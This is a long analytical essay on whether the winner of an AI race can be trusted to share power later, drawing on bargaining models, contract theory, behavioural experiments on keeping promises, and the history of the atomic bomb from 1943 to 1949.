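| 95% | 6,310 | 1.6 | 36.9% |
| 99% | 9,120 | 1.1 | 8.8% |

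Both sides would accept an equal split until the leader's chance of winning passes about 92 percent. Some deal is possible at any odds short of certainty, but at 99 percent the leader would insist on more than nine tenths of everything.

Forethought shows that waiting reduces the surplus on average, even though the surplus can recover if the laggard catches up. If both sides judge the odds sensibly, they cannot expect the odds to move in a particular direction, because their estimates would already reflect any expected change. But the surplus falls more when the leader gains ground than it rises when the laggard gains the same amount. Suppose the leader's chance is 90 percent today and is equally likely to be 99 or 81 percent after next year's news. The surplus will then be either 8.8 or 82.6 percent, an average of about 46 percent, compared with 60 percent today.

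The leader may still want to hold out. If the two sides always split the surplus evenly, the leader in this example gets 6,989 units by settling today but values settling next year at about 7,490. The laggard gets 3,011 today and values waiting at only about 1,350. The laggard can therefore offer the leader 7,600 units now and keep 2,400, which leaves both better off than waiting. This is the most useful result in the model because it gives even a country that thinks it is winning a reason to negotiate early.

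### How much depends on the assumptions

The surplus in the model comes entirely from the countries' dislike of risk. If they had linear utility, so that twice the resources were twice as good, each would value an even chance of winning at about 5,000 units. Together they would want 10,001 of the 10,000 units available, leaving no surplus. Square-root utility, which represents a milder dislike of risk, gives a surplus of 49 percent at even odds, 18 percent at 90:10 and 2 percent at 99:1.

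It's hard to say which of these curves best describes a real government. Will MacAskill, in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), thinks it obvious that 80 percent of a very large pie is better than an 80 percent chance of the whole and a 20 percent chance of nothing. Many leaders would probably agree. But under logarithmic utility, a country with an 80 percent chance of winning would also accept a guaranteed 16 percent, and it is hard to imagine a confident American or Chinese government agreeing to that. With square-root utility it would require at least 64 percent, which seems more realistic. A government that wanted to spread its ideology as widely as possible might have close to linear utility, and one that valued dominance for its own sake might not want to share at all.

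In the previous section's bargaining models, the surplus came from avoiding the costs of war, so it exists even if the countries are not risk-averse. Suppose they have linear utility but the race has a 10 percent chance of destroying everything for both. Racing is then worth about 9,000 units to them together, which leaves a surplus of 10 percent whatever the odds of winning. This surplus gives them a reason to agree before the danger arrives, but they do not have to agree while the winner is still in doubt.

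Forethought also assumes that both sides agree on the odds, but a deal is still possible if they are moderately overconfident. If each country gives itself a 90 percent chance of winning, their minimum demands add up to about 7,960 units, which still leaves something to divide. If each puts its chance above about 92 percent, no split will satisfy both.

The most serious assumption is that the winner will honour the deal. Forethought recognises this commitment problem and is "more hopeful than not" that the parties could solve it. It also argues that a sufficiently attractive deal can be worth trying even if it might collapse. In the model, when each side is equally likely to win, a deal to split everything equally is worth signing at almost any chance of success, provided that trying has no downside. But a country that trusts the deal might slow down, leaving it with only a 30 percent chance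 of winning if the other side cheats. The deal is then worth signing only if it has at least a 32 percent chance of holding.

So an agreement signed early still has to pass the third test. The parties just have to solve the problem of enforcement sooner, when they have more means of solving it because each can still walk away.

### What cannot be left to superintelligence

Someone who favours deferral can reply that the winner will have superintelligent advisers and so will decide better than anyone could today. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, examine this reply by supposing that superintelligence is aligned, meaning that it reliably does what its operators intend, and asking which other problems people could safely leave to it. They would leave some, because there is little point in searching by hand for drugs that AI will soon find much faster,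 or in preparing detailed rules for nanotechnology that will probably arrive late. They then describe several conditions under which waiting fails.

A problem may arise before superintelligence exists to help solve it. For example, a small group could use AI of intermediate ability to take over a country or an AI company. The group would then control superintelligence when it arrived, so nobody else could ask it to restore the balance of power.

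Precedents can also settle a matter long before it becomes urgent. Governments are now developing norms and laws on autonomous weapons that could affect how large their drone armies become. The last major treaty on outer space has barely changed in nearly 60 years, so MacAskill and Moorhouse expect rules written for today's small space industry to influence who may claim far larger resources later.

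Treaties and institutions also take years to negotiate, and better advice would not necessarily speed this up much. Presidents and chief executives serve for years, so voters and boards may choose the people who will control superintelligence well before it exists. Once it does exist, events may move too fast for careful thought. MacAskill and Moorhouse imagine the scientific progress of the past century squeezed into ten years, with political events speeding up to match. At that pace, the Cuban missile crisis would have lasted 31 hours. Robert F. Kennedy, who took part in the negotiations, believed that if they had been forced to decide within 24 hours, their course would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". So even if the choice is still open after the race, the winner may have no time to absorb excellent advice, which weakens the case for waiting.

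Their last condition is the veil of ignorance, the philosopher John Rawls's term for choosing rules without knowing what position one will hold under them. The United States and China might both prefer a guaranteed 20 percent of future power and resources to a 20 percent chance of getting everything, but the winner will lose interest in the deal once it knows it has won. The same applies to safeguards against a takeover at home, which nearly all Americans would probably support today.

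The veil of ignorance is probably the least secure of these arguments because, when applied to countries, it assumes they dislike risk, as the surplus model does. A country with linear utility would be indifferent between the 20 percent and the gamble. Early arrival and time lags matter whatever the parties think of risk, and even if the eventual winner is well-meaning.

MacAskill and Moorhouse also give an example in which an early agreement makes deferral possible. Countries could agree now that nobody will send probes to settle other star systems without wide approval. That would leave the question of who should own the stars to wiser people, when otherwise whoever launched first would settle it. Similarly, in the terms of the 1974 papers, the planners can wait only if somebody protects the forest.

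### The danger of settling too soon

An early agreement can be a lasting mistake. *Carving up the future*, an essay from March 2026, gives the example of Spain and Portugal dividing the Americas. Within 15 months of Columbus's return from his first voyage in March 1493, the two kingdoms had agreed on a line that split the non-Christian world between them, which is why Brazilians speak Portuguese. They agreed on it even though they had no maps of the new lands and Columbus himself thought he had reached Asia.

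Under the surplus model, this was an excellent deal, because each kingdom insured itself against losing everything to the other. But the people who already lived in the Americas had no part in it. Forethought's basic argument for early deals is that they improve the parties' prospects by their own standards and hurt nobody else. An agreement between the United States and China to share the future could easily hurt other people, because most of humanity lives elsewhere.

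Even the signatories may not understand what they are giving away. Forethought's example is the privatisation of Russian industry in the 1990s, when the government gave all citizens equal vouchers for a share of the national wealth. Most Russians were struggling with hyperinflation and knew little about shares, so they sold their vouchers almost immediately for trivial sums, and a small number of insiders became extremely rich. A government without good AI advisers could make a similar mistake in a treaty with one that has them. But the Russians sold cheaply partly because they were desperate, and a country that had already lost the AI race might be desperate too, so the example also shows the danger of bargaining from weakness.

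Toby Ord and MacAskill have proposed postponing the largest questions for much longer, during a "long reflection" in which humanity is safe from catastrophe and works out what a good future would be before doing anything irreversible. MacAskill has suggested that it might be worth spending many centuries on this.

Nate Soares's *Don't leave your fingerprints on the future* (2022) gives a version of this plan for AI developers. Soares expects that a small group will have to use powerful AI to stop anyone from destroying the world with it. Soares argues that the group should do only that, then hand the question of humanity's future to some healthy process that allows for moral growth, without fixing the values of any company, nation or generation. He asks readers to imagine that the Romans had been able to make their morals permanent 2,000 years ago.

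This is the most principled form of deferral, and Soares gives several reasons to think it would work. Once the danger is over, people can take as long as they need, and scientists have a good record on hard problems when nobody rushes them. Anyone able to build safe superintelligence must be unusually competent and sane, and so is more likely to see why they should give up control. Most people would also do worse by their own standards if they locked in their present views. The serious alignment researchers Soares knows of are all trying to avoid imposing their own values.

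Apart from the record of science, these are all reasons to expect the winner to remain willing. They are persuasive about the people Soares has in mind, but much less so about a president, a general or a company's shareholders. Gwern's warning that the people who urge a race will probably not decide what to do with the victory applies here too. One commenter on the essay preferred an agreement between the major states before anyone deploys such a system, noting that the ideas behind nuclear deterrence took shape around 1960 and led to a treaty in 1972, and that Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons in 1968 and countries signed it four years later. Someone replied that AI might take only one to five years to go from matching the best scientists to far surpassing them. Both may be right, in which case the negotiations would have to start before the need for them was obvious.

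Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *Liberalism Forever*, ask what a long reflection would require in practice. Even at 3 percent annual growth, the economy would be more than 350 times larger after 200 years. A society that wanted to think for 200 years before allowing a change that large would have to block it, perhaps by banning space settlement and AI development. If a long reflection only means that people keep debating and revising their values, liberal societies have been doing it for centuries. A superintelligence could instead do millions of years' worth of thinking in an hour, but society would then have to either obey its verdict, which would be illiberal, or treat the verdict as one more contribution to the debate, which might persuade nobody.

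The objection about growth matters for deferral because, to keep humanity's long-run future open for centuries, someone must have the power to stop everyone else from acting and keep that power for as long as the reflection lasts.

Goldstein and Salib worry less than most writers about early mistakes. They point out that Rockefeller and Carnegie gained enormous early advantages in oil and steel, yet neither Standard Oil nor U.S. Steel dominates world markets today. Markets moved resources to people who could use them better, and the American government broke up Standard Oil. If ordinary institutions can undo a bad start, the parties lose less whether they wait or agree too soon. The comparison holds only while the institutions are stronger than the winner, because no government could break up a company that had a decisive strategic advantage over it.

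*Carving up the future* suggests that early agreements should rule out only what almost everyone would reject, such as immortal dictators or a single culture everywhere for ever. People are unlikely to change their minds about such things, so this would reduce the risk of foolish terms. Owen Cotton-Barratt goes further in a reply to finm's *Should we make grand deals about post-AGI outcomes?* (2026), a forum summary of the Forethought paper. He suggests that the parties could agree only on general principles and trust wiser people in the future to interpret them fairly. But they would still have to agree on who those people will be.

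### Agreeing on who decides

Economists have studied the same difficulty in business contracts, which never cover everything that might happen. Grossman and Hart (1986), in *The Costs and Benefits of Ownership*, distinguish the specific rights a contract lists from the residual rights, which are the rights to decide everything it leaves out. They define ownership as holding the residual rights. In their simplest example, a publisher pays a printer for a fixed number of copies of a book, then wants more because it sells better than expected. If the contract does not mention a second print run, the owner of the printing press decides whether there will be one.

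An agreement that leaves out the use of superintelligence, or no agreement at all, would likewise leave the decision to whoever controlled the machines. Deferring the decision therefore keeps its content open but, by default, gives the winner the right to make it.

Hart (2017), in *Incomplete Contracts and Control*, explains why this affects behaviour long before anything goes wrong. For example, a power plant could save money by building next to a coal mine and signing a long-term contract for pure coal, but nobody can list every possible impurity in advance. If ash becomes a problem ten years later and the contract does not mention it, the mine can demand a high price for cleaner coal because the plant has no other supplier nearby. A plant that foresees this may instead build halfway between several mines, although transport will cost more.

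Countries that expect to depend on a winner's goodwill have a similar reason to pay for their independence. They may build expensive AI programmes of their own, which would intensify the race. If they had a secure say in the decisions that matter most to them, it would be less risky for them to rely on someone else's systems.

The power plant could solve its problem by buying the mine. It would then hold the residual rights and could order cleaner coal. But the mine's manager, now an employee, would need permission to try new ideas and might lose some of the profit from them, so she would have less reason to think of any. Both sides value control, so giving all of it to one discourages the other. Hart and John Moore later extended the theory to joint ownership and arrangements with many owners and workers. An AI agreement involves the same trade-off. A partner with no say may stop contributing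 chips or talent, while a partner with a veto over everything can block the project until the others meet its demands.

Control can also change hands when circumstances change. Hart describes a model by Philippe Aghion and Patrick Bolton in which it can be best for a manager to control a company in some conditions and for an investor to control it in others. Steven Kaplan and Per Strömberg found that real venture capital contracts often shift control in this way. Investors may gain control of the board if earnings fall below a stated level, and give up most of their control if the company does very well. An AI agreement could leave a developer in charge until its systems reached a defined capability, then pass certain decisions to a wider group. Both sides would need a trigger they could check, and a checkable measure of AI capability is harder to find than a company's earnings.

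Decision rights allow the parties to act early and still benefit from waiting. In the stylised example, they would agree now on who will choose between the two policies once it is known which is right. If the winner alone decides and the chance of survival is 45 percent, waiting is worth 50.5, less than the 60 from deciding now. If shared decision rights raised the chance to 70 percent, waiting would be worth 73.

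Grossman and Hart's theory assumes that a court will uphold whatever rights the contract assigns, and nobody can promise that to the loser of an AI race. Hart adds that even where courts work well, buying the mine does the power plant little good if only the present manager can run it, because she could demand a huge pay rise before agreeing to dig cleaner coal. Similarly, a foreign government's vote on how to use a superintelligence would be worth little if only the winner's own engineers could operate it or shut it down.

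## Experiments and simulation games

In the bargaining models, the stronger side takes what it can and the weaker side expects it to. Researchers have tested both assumptions by paying people to play simplified versions of these games.

### Do people fight because they expect to grow weaker?

In *The Dark Side of the Future* (2011), Tingley had 72 students play Fearon's game for money in anonymous pairs. The pie was worth $1 in each period, and a war cost each player 20 cents. Player A, who made the offers to player B, had a 30 percent chance of winning a war in the first period and 70 percent from the second period on. B was therefore stronger at the start but knew that A would become stronger in the second period.

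Tingley varied only the chance that the game would continue after each period. When that chance was 70 percent, B should always have fought at once, because fighting was worth about $2.13 to B on average and peace at most $1.56. Even if A gave up the whole first pie, A could then keep most of every later one. When the chance was 30 percent, the later pies mattered less, and B should have accepted any first offer of at least 73 cents.

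Each student played 11 opponents and then repeated the series. In the second series, players rejected 63 percent of first offers when the game was likely to continue and 51 percent when it was not. That difference is suggestive but not conclusive (p = 0.08 on a one-sided test), and it was smaller over both series combined, at 58 percent versus 53 percent. The effect is much clearer among generous offers of 70 cents or more. In the second series, players rejected 61 percent of these when the game was likely to continue and 35 percent when it was not.

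The theory predicted rejection rates of 100 percent and zero, so it got the direction of the difference right but greatly overstated its size. In the second series, A offered only 63 cents on average when the game was likely to be short, which explains some of the unnecessary wars. But B also often refused better offers.

Tingley's result counts against the hope that repeated dealings will keep a winner honest. A longer future made agreement harder because B had more to lose by being weak. The students seem to have needed practice to see this, since the difference between the two versions appeared mainly in the second series. Governments would get no practice in an AI race, though they could hire people who know the theory.

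In Tingley's game, power always shifted and nobody could make a binding promise, so the game cannot show which of the two caused the trouble. Quek (2015), in *Rationalist Experiments on War*, separated them. Two players, described in the instructions as national leaders in a crisis, bargained over 10 points worth 50 cents each. A war would cost each player 2 points. At first the players were equally strong, and a war would give each of them 5 points before costs. Later, a war would give player A 7 points and player B only 3, again before costs.

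A proposed a division while the two were still equally strong, and B could accept it or fight. If B accepted, A grew stronger and the game went on to a second stage. In one version, the computer then enforced A's original proposal. In the other, A could demand more, and B could accept or fight from its weaker position.

B can get 3 points by fighting immediately. If the computer enforces the proposal, A can ask for 7 and leave B those 3 without a war. Without enforcement, B should expect A to raise its demand to 9 once A is stronger, since B could then get only 1 point from a war. B therefore fights at once, and both end up with 3. A gets 4 points fewer than it would have with enforcement, so the leader in a race has a selfish reason to want its promises enforced.

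Quek found that removing enforcement sharply increased conflict, even though power shifted just as far with enforcement as without it. Hiding each player's costs of war from the other made no significant difference. The enforcement result is good evidence that people can accept a rival's growing strength if they can rely on its promises. But in the experiment a computer enforced those promises perfectly, and nobody has yet found a way to do that for a country with superintelligence.

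Abbink, Dong and Huang (2022) found that players almost never fought such wars when fighting was very costly and the rising power made a large enough offer in the first stage. War between nuclear rivals would be similarly destructive, but a leader that puts off discussing terms until it has won would not make that early offer.

### How many winners share when they need not?

These games measure the weaker side's distrust. Testing whether that distrust is justified would require an experiment in which people promise to share, some of them win, and the winners then decide whether to keep their promise.

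Barr (2003), in *Risk Pooling, Commitment, and Information*, ran a gambling experiment with 678 people in 23 Zimbabwean villages. Each villager chose one of six gambles, ranging from a guaranteed 100 Zimbabwean dollars to an even chance of nothing or 400, about what two days of casual labour paid. The villagers gambled again the next day, and in 20 of the villages they could first form groups that would share all their winnings equally. Barr varied whether members could leave their group after seeing the result of their own gamble.

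| What members could do after seeing their own result | Villagers who joined a group | Winners who left with their money |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing, because sharing was compulsory | 69% | Not possible |
| Leave in secret | 41% | 7 of 32 |
| Leave by raising a hand in front of everyone | About a third | 1 of 34 |

78 percent of winners kept their promise when they could have broken it in secret, and nearly all did when their neighbours were watching. These figures support deferral, but they probably overstate how often the average villager would keep such a promise, because people chose their own partners, presumably avoiding anyone they distrusted, and most stayed out when sharing was voluntary.

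Staying in the group also required only a modest sacrifice from winners. Suppose two partners each choose the gamble that pays 300 or 60. A winner who doesn't yet know how the partner did can keep 300, or stay in the group and receive 240 on average, a fifth less.

Most winners kept their unenforced promises to share, but villagers acted as if the promises gave them no insurance. When sharing was compulsory, over a quarter of villagers chose one of the two riskiest gambles, which also paid the most on average. When members could leave, only 10 to 13 percent chose one of them, about the same as in villages where nobody could share. A trustworthy winner of the AI race would have the same difficulty, because its rivals would have to decide how to behave before they could find out that it was trustworthy.

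Making departures public kept winners in their groups but did not persuade more people to join, and the groups were smaller. Barr suggests that some villagers stayed out because they feared giving in to temptation and being shamed for it, or because they did not want to quarrel with a neighbour who cheated. *Risk Sharing, Commitment, and Information* (Barr and Genicot, 2008) likewise reports that people shared less when commitment was weaker, but sometimes shared more when defections were hidden. Inspectors who could expose violations of an AI agreement but not prevent them might therefore reassure the parties less than expected.

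Some evidence suggests that the villagers behaved in the game as they do in ordinary life. In five of the villages, another researcher had recorded which households helped each other. In four of these, the groups in the game resembled the real networks of help, though the statistical evidence for each village was modest.

*Risk Pooling, Risk Preferences, and Social Networks* (Attanasio, Barr and colleagues, 2011) reports a larger run of the secret version, with 2,512 people from poor households in 70 Colombian municipalities. Of these, 86 percent joined a group, so people are sometimes willing to make promises that nobody enforces. Six percent of all participants left their group after winning and 2 percent after losing. Since each gamble had even odds, about one in seven of the winners who had promised to share must have broken their word. The experiment had no version with compulsory sharing,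 so it didn't measure how much enforcement would have added.

In pairs of close friends or relatives, nobody left. Among pairs who knew each other less well, one partner left in 11 percent and both left in another 1 percent. Most people therefore kept a promise even to someone they did not know well, when they could have broken it undetected. This is the best experimental evidence for trusting the winner of a race to keep its promises.

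People who have promised nothing are less generous. *Just Luck* (Cappelen, Konow and colleagues, 2013) reports an experiment on how people share after taking risks with no prior agreement. According to the 2010 draft, 78 students at a Norwegian business school chose between a safe payment and an even chance of 800 kroner (about $127) or nothing. The experimenters then paired them anonymously and pooled each pair's earnings, and each student proposed how to divide the total. Another 41 students received a fixed fee to divide other people's money as impartial spectators.

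When one risk-taker had been lucky and the other unlucky, the spectators gave the unlucky one about 30 percent of the money on average, and they split it equally in more than 40 percent of cases. The students with their own money at stake split the money equally in only about 20 percent of all their decisions and took everything in most of the rest. The figures for these students include decisions by the unlucky as well as the lucky, so they do not isolate how winners behave.

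The two groups disagreed little about what was fair. Cappelen and colleagues estimate that about 40 percent of people in each group thought that those who had started with equal chances should keep whatever they got. About 30 percent wanted to equalise everything, and the rest wanted to compensate people for bad luck but not for their choices. The difference was that the students with money at stake also gave weight to their own income.

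The winner of an AI race might therefore keep the gains for two reasons. It might sincerely believe that it owes nothing because everyone was free to compete, or it might know that it ought to share and still not do so. A promise made earlier could help in both cases. The contrast between Norway and Colombia is consistent with this but cannot prove it, since the Colombians were also dealing with people from their own communities.

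### Rules chosen before people know their position

In *Using the Veil of Ignorance to Align AI Systems with Principles of Justice* (2023), Laura Weidinger and colleagues ran five studies with 2,508 participants to test whether people choose fairer rules when they do not know whom the rules will favour. In the basic set-up, members of a group harvested trees, some in rich fields and some in poor ones. Each participant chose the principle an AI assistant would follow, either maximising the group's total harvest or giving priority to the worst-off.

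Participants who did not know which field they would get were more likely to choose the principle that favoured the worst-off. They were also more likely to stand by their choice in a later round, when they knew their position and some had a selfish reason to change their minds. So an early choice may make the winner more willing to keep to it, as well as binding a winner who is reluctant.

The insurance argument for early agreements works only if the parties dislike risk. In the same study, Weidinger and colleagues found that attitudes to risk did not adequately explain the choices, and that people who did not know their position more often gave fairness as their reason. If governments reasoned in the same way, they might agree to share even if they were willing to gamble. But participants were choosing how an assistant would divide its help in a short game, and they had much less to lose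 by standing by that choice than a government would by giving up control of a superintelligence.

### Games about AI races

Simulation games come closer to the subject but give weaker evidence. In *Intelligence Rising*, teams play governments and technology companies competing to develop advanced AI, while facilitators decide how events unfold. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024), by Ross Gruetzemacher and colleagues, draws on the experience of facilitators who ran 43 games over four years. International agreements were a recurring theme, as was the difficulty of making them robust. Cybersecurity often mattered a great deal, and unexpected crises could change the course of a game.

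This fits the idea that competitors see the value of a deal but struggle to rely on it, though it doesn't show how often real governments would reach one. The designers decide what each technology can do, and the facilitators judge whether a sabotage attempt works or an inspection detects cheating. If they believe races are dangerous, races in the game will tend to be dangerous. The players know they are in an exercise and may want to try something dramatic. Games also differ in many ways, so if one ends well, nobody can be sure an early agreement was the reason.

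Simulation games can still reveal possibilities that planners have missed, such as a team that wins and then finds that its members disagree about what to do. To test properly whether decisions can wait, organisers would have to continue the game after one team wins and leave that team free to break its promises. They would also have to run the game many times, with some groups agreeing before the win on how to use the capability and others waiting until afterwards, while keeping everything else as similar as possible.

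### Small stakes and equal players

Tingley's students earned about $20 each, and even the Norwegian prizes were trivial compared with control of the world's most powerful technology. The supplement to *Rationalist Experiments on War* argues that small stakes may understate the commitment problem, because people are probably less trusting when a broken promise could get people killed than when it could only lose them money. That seems right for the side that has to trust. Higher stakes could also give the winner more reason to break its promise, so the honesty rates in Zimbabwe and Colombia are more likely to overstate than understate how honest the winner of an AI race would be.

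The experiments also tested students and villagers rather than heads of government. Tingley suggests that experienced decision-makers might follow the theory more closely, since his students did so as they learned. A more important difference is that the villagers who made a promise had to keep it themselves, within about a day, whereas the winner of an AI race might have to honour a promise that a previous government made years before.

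The experiments are least informative about power. In Quek's game, the stronger player's share of the prize in a war rose only from 50 to 70 percent, and the weaker player could still do some damage by fighting. In Barr's villages, a winner who cheated went home to the same neighbours and might need their help after the next bad harvest. Winning a gamble did not free anyone from depending on the others, even when nobody could find out who had left. A decisive strategic advantage would free the winner from that dependence, but no experimenter could ethically give one participant lasting power over the rest.

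## The atomic bomb: decisions on use and control, 1943 to 1949

From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had atomic bombs. It built them in what its scientists believed was a race with Germany, and its leaders put off deciding what to do with the bomb if Germany dropped out and who should control it after the war. This is the closest historical case to winning first and deciding later, but it is only one case. *International Control of Powerful Technology* (Zaidi and Dafoe, 2021) advises learning from the decisions made along the way rather than from the outcome, which a single shock might have changed.

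### The race ended before the bomb was ready

All the major powers of the Second World War looked into atomic weapons, but only the United States paid for production on an industrial scale. Its programme, the Manhattan Project, employed a thousandth of the American population at its peak (Ord, 2022, *Lessons from the Development of the Atomic Bomb*). Many of its physicists had fled Europe and feared that Hitler would get the bomb first. But German leaders had decided against a full-scale programme in 1942, because they did not expect it to produce a weapon in time for the war. The Americans found good evidence of this only in late 1944, when an Army intelligence mission captured the papers of German physicists in Strasbourg.

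Work continued at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, and very few people left. One was Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist in the British team. He explains in *Rotblat Account* that he had wanted a weapon to deter Hitler from using one, so he had no reason to stay once the Germans had abandoned their project. He sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944.

Rotblat also asked why colleagues with the same motive stayed. The most common answer was curiosity. These scientists wanted to know whether their calculations were right, and thought the debate about using the bomb should wait until after the first test. Others wanted to wait until Japan had surrendered, because the bomb might save American lives. Some agreed with Rotblat but feared for their careers. He thought most scientists had no such scruples and were content to let others decide. The test took place on 16 July 1945,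 only three weeks before the bombing of Hiroshima, so those who had waited for it had little time left for debate.

By then the project had other aims. Arjun Makhijani of the Institute for Energy and Environmental Research describes an official discussion, more than a year before the Allied landings in Normandy, in which the planners preferred a Japanese target to a German one because they thought the Germans would be more likely to learn from the weapon. General Leslie Groves, who ran the project, set out its purpose in April 1945 in *Memorandum by General Leslie R. Groves, to Secretary of War Stimson*. He expected the bomb to end the war sooner and thought the United States would be much safer if it kept its lead.

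Rotblat recalled Groves saying over dinner in March 1944 that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets. Rotblat wrote this forty years later and did not vouch for the exact words. But Groves told Fred Freed in a 1963 interview that almost from the start he had wanted to keep the project's secrets from Russia.

The money already spent also made the project hard to stop. By Ord's figures, the United States spent more than a hundred times as much in the project's last three years as in the three before. Much of this paid for factories. At the gas-diffusion plant, which enriched uranium, construction accounted for 89 percent of the cost. With the factories built, finishing the first bombs would cost comparatively little. That was a logical reason to continue, though the money already spent was not. Officials also worried about blame. In March 1945 James Byrnes, who was running the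 wartime economy, warned President Roosevelt that spending was approaching $2 billion and that Congress would investigate relentlessly if the project failed.

Secrecy made it hard for a doubter to persuade anyone else. When Rotblat asked to leave, the intelligence chief at Los Alamos produced a dossier accusing him of planning to parachute into Soviet-held Poland with the secrets of the bomb. Much of it was easy to disprove. The chief admitted it was worthless but still insisted that Rotblat tell nobody why he was leaving. The official story was that Rotblat was worried about his wife, whom he had left in Poland.

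Only a few people could have reopened the question, and most of them were responsible for finishing the bomb. According to a wartime report published by the National Security Archive, one small committee, with Groves in executive charge, oversaw both the bomb's manufacture and the plans for its use. Roosevelt could have stopped the project, but he died in April 1945. His successor, Harry Truman, had known almost nothing about it and got his first full briefing from Stimson and Groves. By then, the plans for using the bomb had taken shape, as Burr (2005) notes in *The Atomic Bomb and the End of World War II*.

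Historians disagree about how much Truman decided. Burr reports that Gar Alperovitz and Martin Sherwin think Truman made a real choice between different forms of diplomacy and warfare, while Barton Bernstein thinks Truman never questioned the assumption that the United States would use the bomb. Robert Norris calls Truman's decision "a decision not to override previous plans to use the bomb". On the last two accounts, the bombing of Japan would go ahead unless someone decided to stop it.

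### Who tried to decide sooner

The Danish physicist Niels Bohr learned of the project after escaping from occupied Denmark in 1943. In a memorandum of July 1944, later made public in *Bohr Letter to UN* (Bohr, 1950), he warned that "any temporary advantage, however great, may be outweighed by a perpetual menace". He wanted the United States and Britain to consult their Soviet ally about controlling the bomb before anyone used it. The timing was essential because, according to an essay in The New York Review of Books, Bohr, who had close friends in Russia, was certain that the wartime alliance would not survive the peace as things stood.

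Bohr saw the British prime minister, Winston Churchill, in May 1944 and Roosevelt in August. In September the two leaders met at Roosevelt's home at Hyde Park and rejected the idea of telling the world about the bomb in order to seek an international agreement. *The Roosevelt-Churchill "Tube Alloys" Deal* (1944), named after the British code word for the project, also calls for enquiries into Bohr's activities to ensure that he leaked nothing, "particularly to the Russians".

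Some of those who dismissed Bohr's proposal may not have understood it. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, attended a White House meeting about Bohr a few days later. Bush (1944), in *Bush's Memo of Conference*, recorded his belief that Bohr wanted to use the bomb as a threat against Germany and to have Britain and America keep the peace with it afterwards. The second aim is nearly the opposite of what Bohr had written.

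Bush had meanwhile reached conclusions close to Bohr's actual ones. At the same meeting he learned that Roosevelt meant to share the bomb with Britain after the war, but he could not object because Churchill's scientific adviser was in the room. Three days later, according to his *Memorandum to Dr. Conant* (Bush, 1944), he told Stimson he feared that an Anglo-American monopoly might drive Russia to develop the weapon in secret and lead to a clash in perhaps twenty years. Stimson was sympathetic but doubted that anyone could hold Roosevelt's attention long enough to explain this. He thought they should try anyway, "even if it did no more than to make the record complete".

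On 30 September Bush and James Conant, another senior science administrator, gave Stimson their proposal. According to the official history *The Manhattan Project*, they expected the lead to last no more than three or four years. They proposed that all countries exchange scientific information under an international organisation, whose inspectors could enter any atomic laboratory, factory or military site in the world. This detailed plan existed more than nine months before the first test, but according to the Department of Energy's *First Steps Toward International Control*, neither Bush nor Stimson ever sent it to Roosevelt, who could have acted on it.

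Stimson did not set up the Interim Committee, which was to consider the bomb's future, until May 1945. Its members included Bush, Conant and Byrnes, who was about to become Secretary of State. At its meeting on 31 May, Robert Oppenheimer, the director of Los Alamos, suggested that countries freely exchange information on peaceful uses. According to the Nuclear Museum, General George Marshall, the Army's chief of staff, even proposed inviting two Soviet scientists to watch the first test. Byrnes wanted to push ahead alone and use the monopoly to make the Soviets easier to deal with. Groves thought the Soviets would need twenty years to catch up. The committee mostly followed Byrnes and tentatively decided that the United States should stay ahead while seeking political agreements. It also agreed that the best target would be a war plant surrounded by workers' houses.

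Scientists outside this circle had more trouble reaching decision-makers. Leo Szilard, whose warnings in 1939 helped start the project, went to the White House on 25 May. Truman's staff sent him to Byrnes in South Carolina, according to a timeline from Stanford. Szilard gave Byrnes a memorandum on the dangers of the postwar world but did not change Byrnes's mind.

In June a group of scientists in Chicago under James Franck warned that a surprise attack on Japan would start an arms race and destroy the trust that an agreement on control would need. Their report, now usually called the Franck Report, recommended first showing the bomb to international observers in an uninhabited place. Franck took it to Washington but did not get to see Stimson. The Interim Committee's scientific advisers, Oppenheimer among them, answered that they could propose no demonstration likely to end the war. In July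 Szilard and 69 others signed a petition asking Truman not to use the bomb unless Japan had refused to surrender on publicly stated terms. They sent it through official channels, where Groves's office held it up, and Truman did not see it before the bombing.

The scientists' one success came on 21 June, when the Interim Committee, at the urging of Oppenheimer and others, recommended that Truman tell the Soviets about the bomb. It added that he might suggest talks on making the bomb "an aid to peace". At the Potsdam conference on 24 July, Truman walked over to the Soviet leader, Joseph Stalin, without his own interpreter and mentioned a new weapon of unusual destructive force, but he did not mention talks. Stalin already knew about the project from his spies.

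### What happened to the promise to Britain

Roosevelt and Churchill did agree with each other in advance on how to use and control the bomb. In the *Quebec Agreement* (1943), they promised never to use it against each other, and not to use it against anyone else or pass on information about it without each other's consent. The President would decide what share of any industrial benefits Britain should have. Britain had been the first to start a concerted bomb programme, but it could not afford the factories in wartime, so it sent its scientists to join the American project. In return it received a say in decisions about the bomb. At Hyde Park a year later, the two leaders added that full military and commercial collaboration would continue after Japan's defeat "unless and until terminated by joint agreement".

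The United States respected these terms during the war. The State Department's *Minutes of a Meeting of the Combined Policy Committee* (1945) show that on 4 July 1945, at the Pentagon, Field Marshal Wilson gave Britain's consent to the use of the bomb against Japan.

The promise of postwar collaboration lasted less than a year after victory. Roosevelt had not shown the Hyde Park text to any of his advisers, and after his death the responsible American officials had no authenticated copy. Stimson had to ask the British for one, and Churchill enclosed a photograph of the document with *Prime Minister Churchill to the Secretary of War (Stimson)*. Congress knew nothing about either agreement when it debated a law on atomic energy in 1946. In April a committee added strict secrecy rules to the bill, according to *Liminal 1946* (2013), a post on the nuclear history blog Restricted Data. Truman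 signed the bill on 1 August.

Under the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, the United States would share industrial information once "effective and enforceable safeguards" against its military use could exist. The law set no date for this and did not say who would judge the safeguards. In practice it cut off Britain and Canada, which had contributed people and technology to the project. In 1947 Britain decided to build its own bomb. A year later it gave up its veto over American use of the bomb, in a deal that gave the United States more of their jointly controlled uranium and gave Britain limited information. Senator Brien McMahon, the law's sponsor, later told Churchill that there would have been no such law if he had seen the Quebec Agreement.

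This case is evidence against the view that agreeing early is enough. Two friendly democracies wrote down the terms in advance and gave the weaker partner a veto. But the agreement depended on the word of Roosevelt, who died, and Churchill, who lost an election in July 1945. Neither legislature had approved it. Britain had already handed over most of what it had to offer, so the uranium was its best remaining means of pressure. Secrecy did as much damage as bad faith, because many of the Americans who broke the agreement did not know it existed. Britain paid for a costly programme of its own because it could not rely on its partner, as Hart's theory of contracts would predict.

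### Offering control after victory

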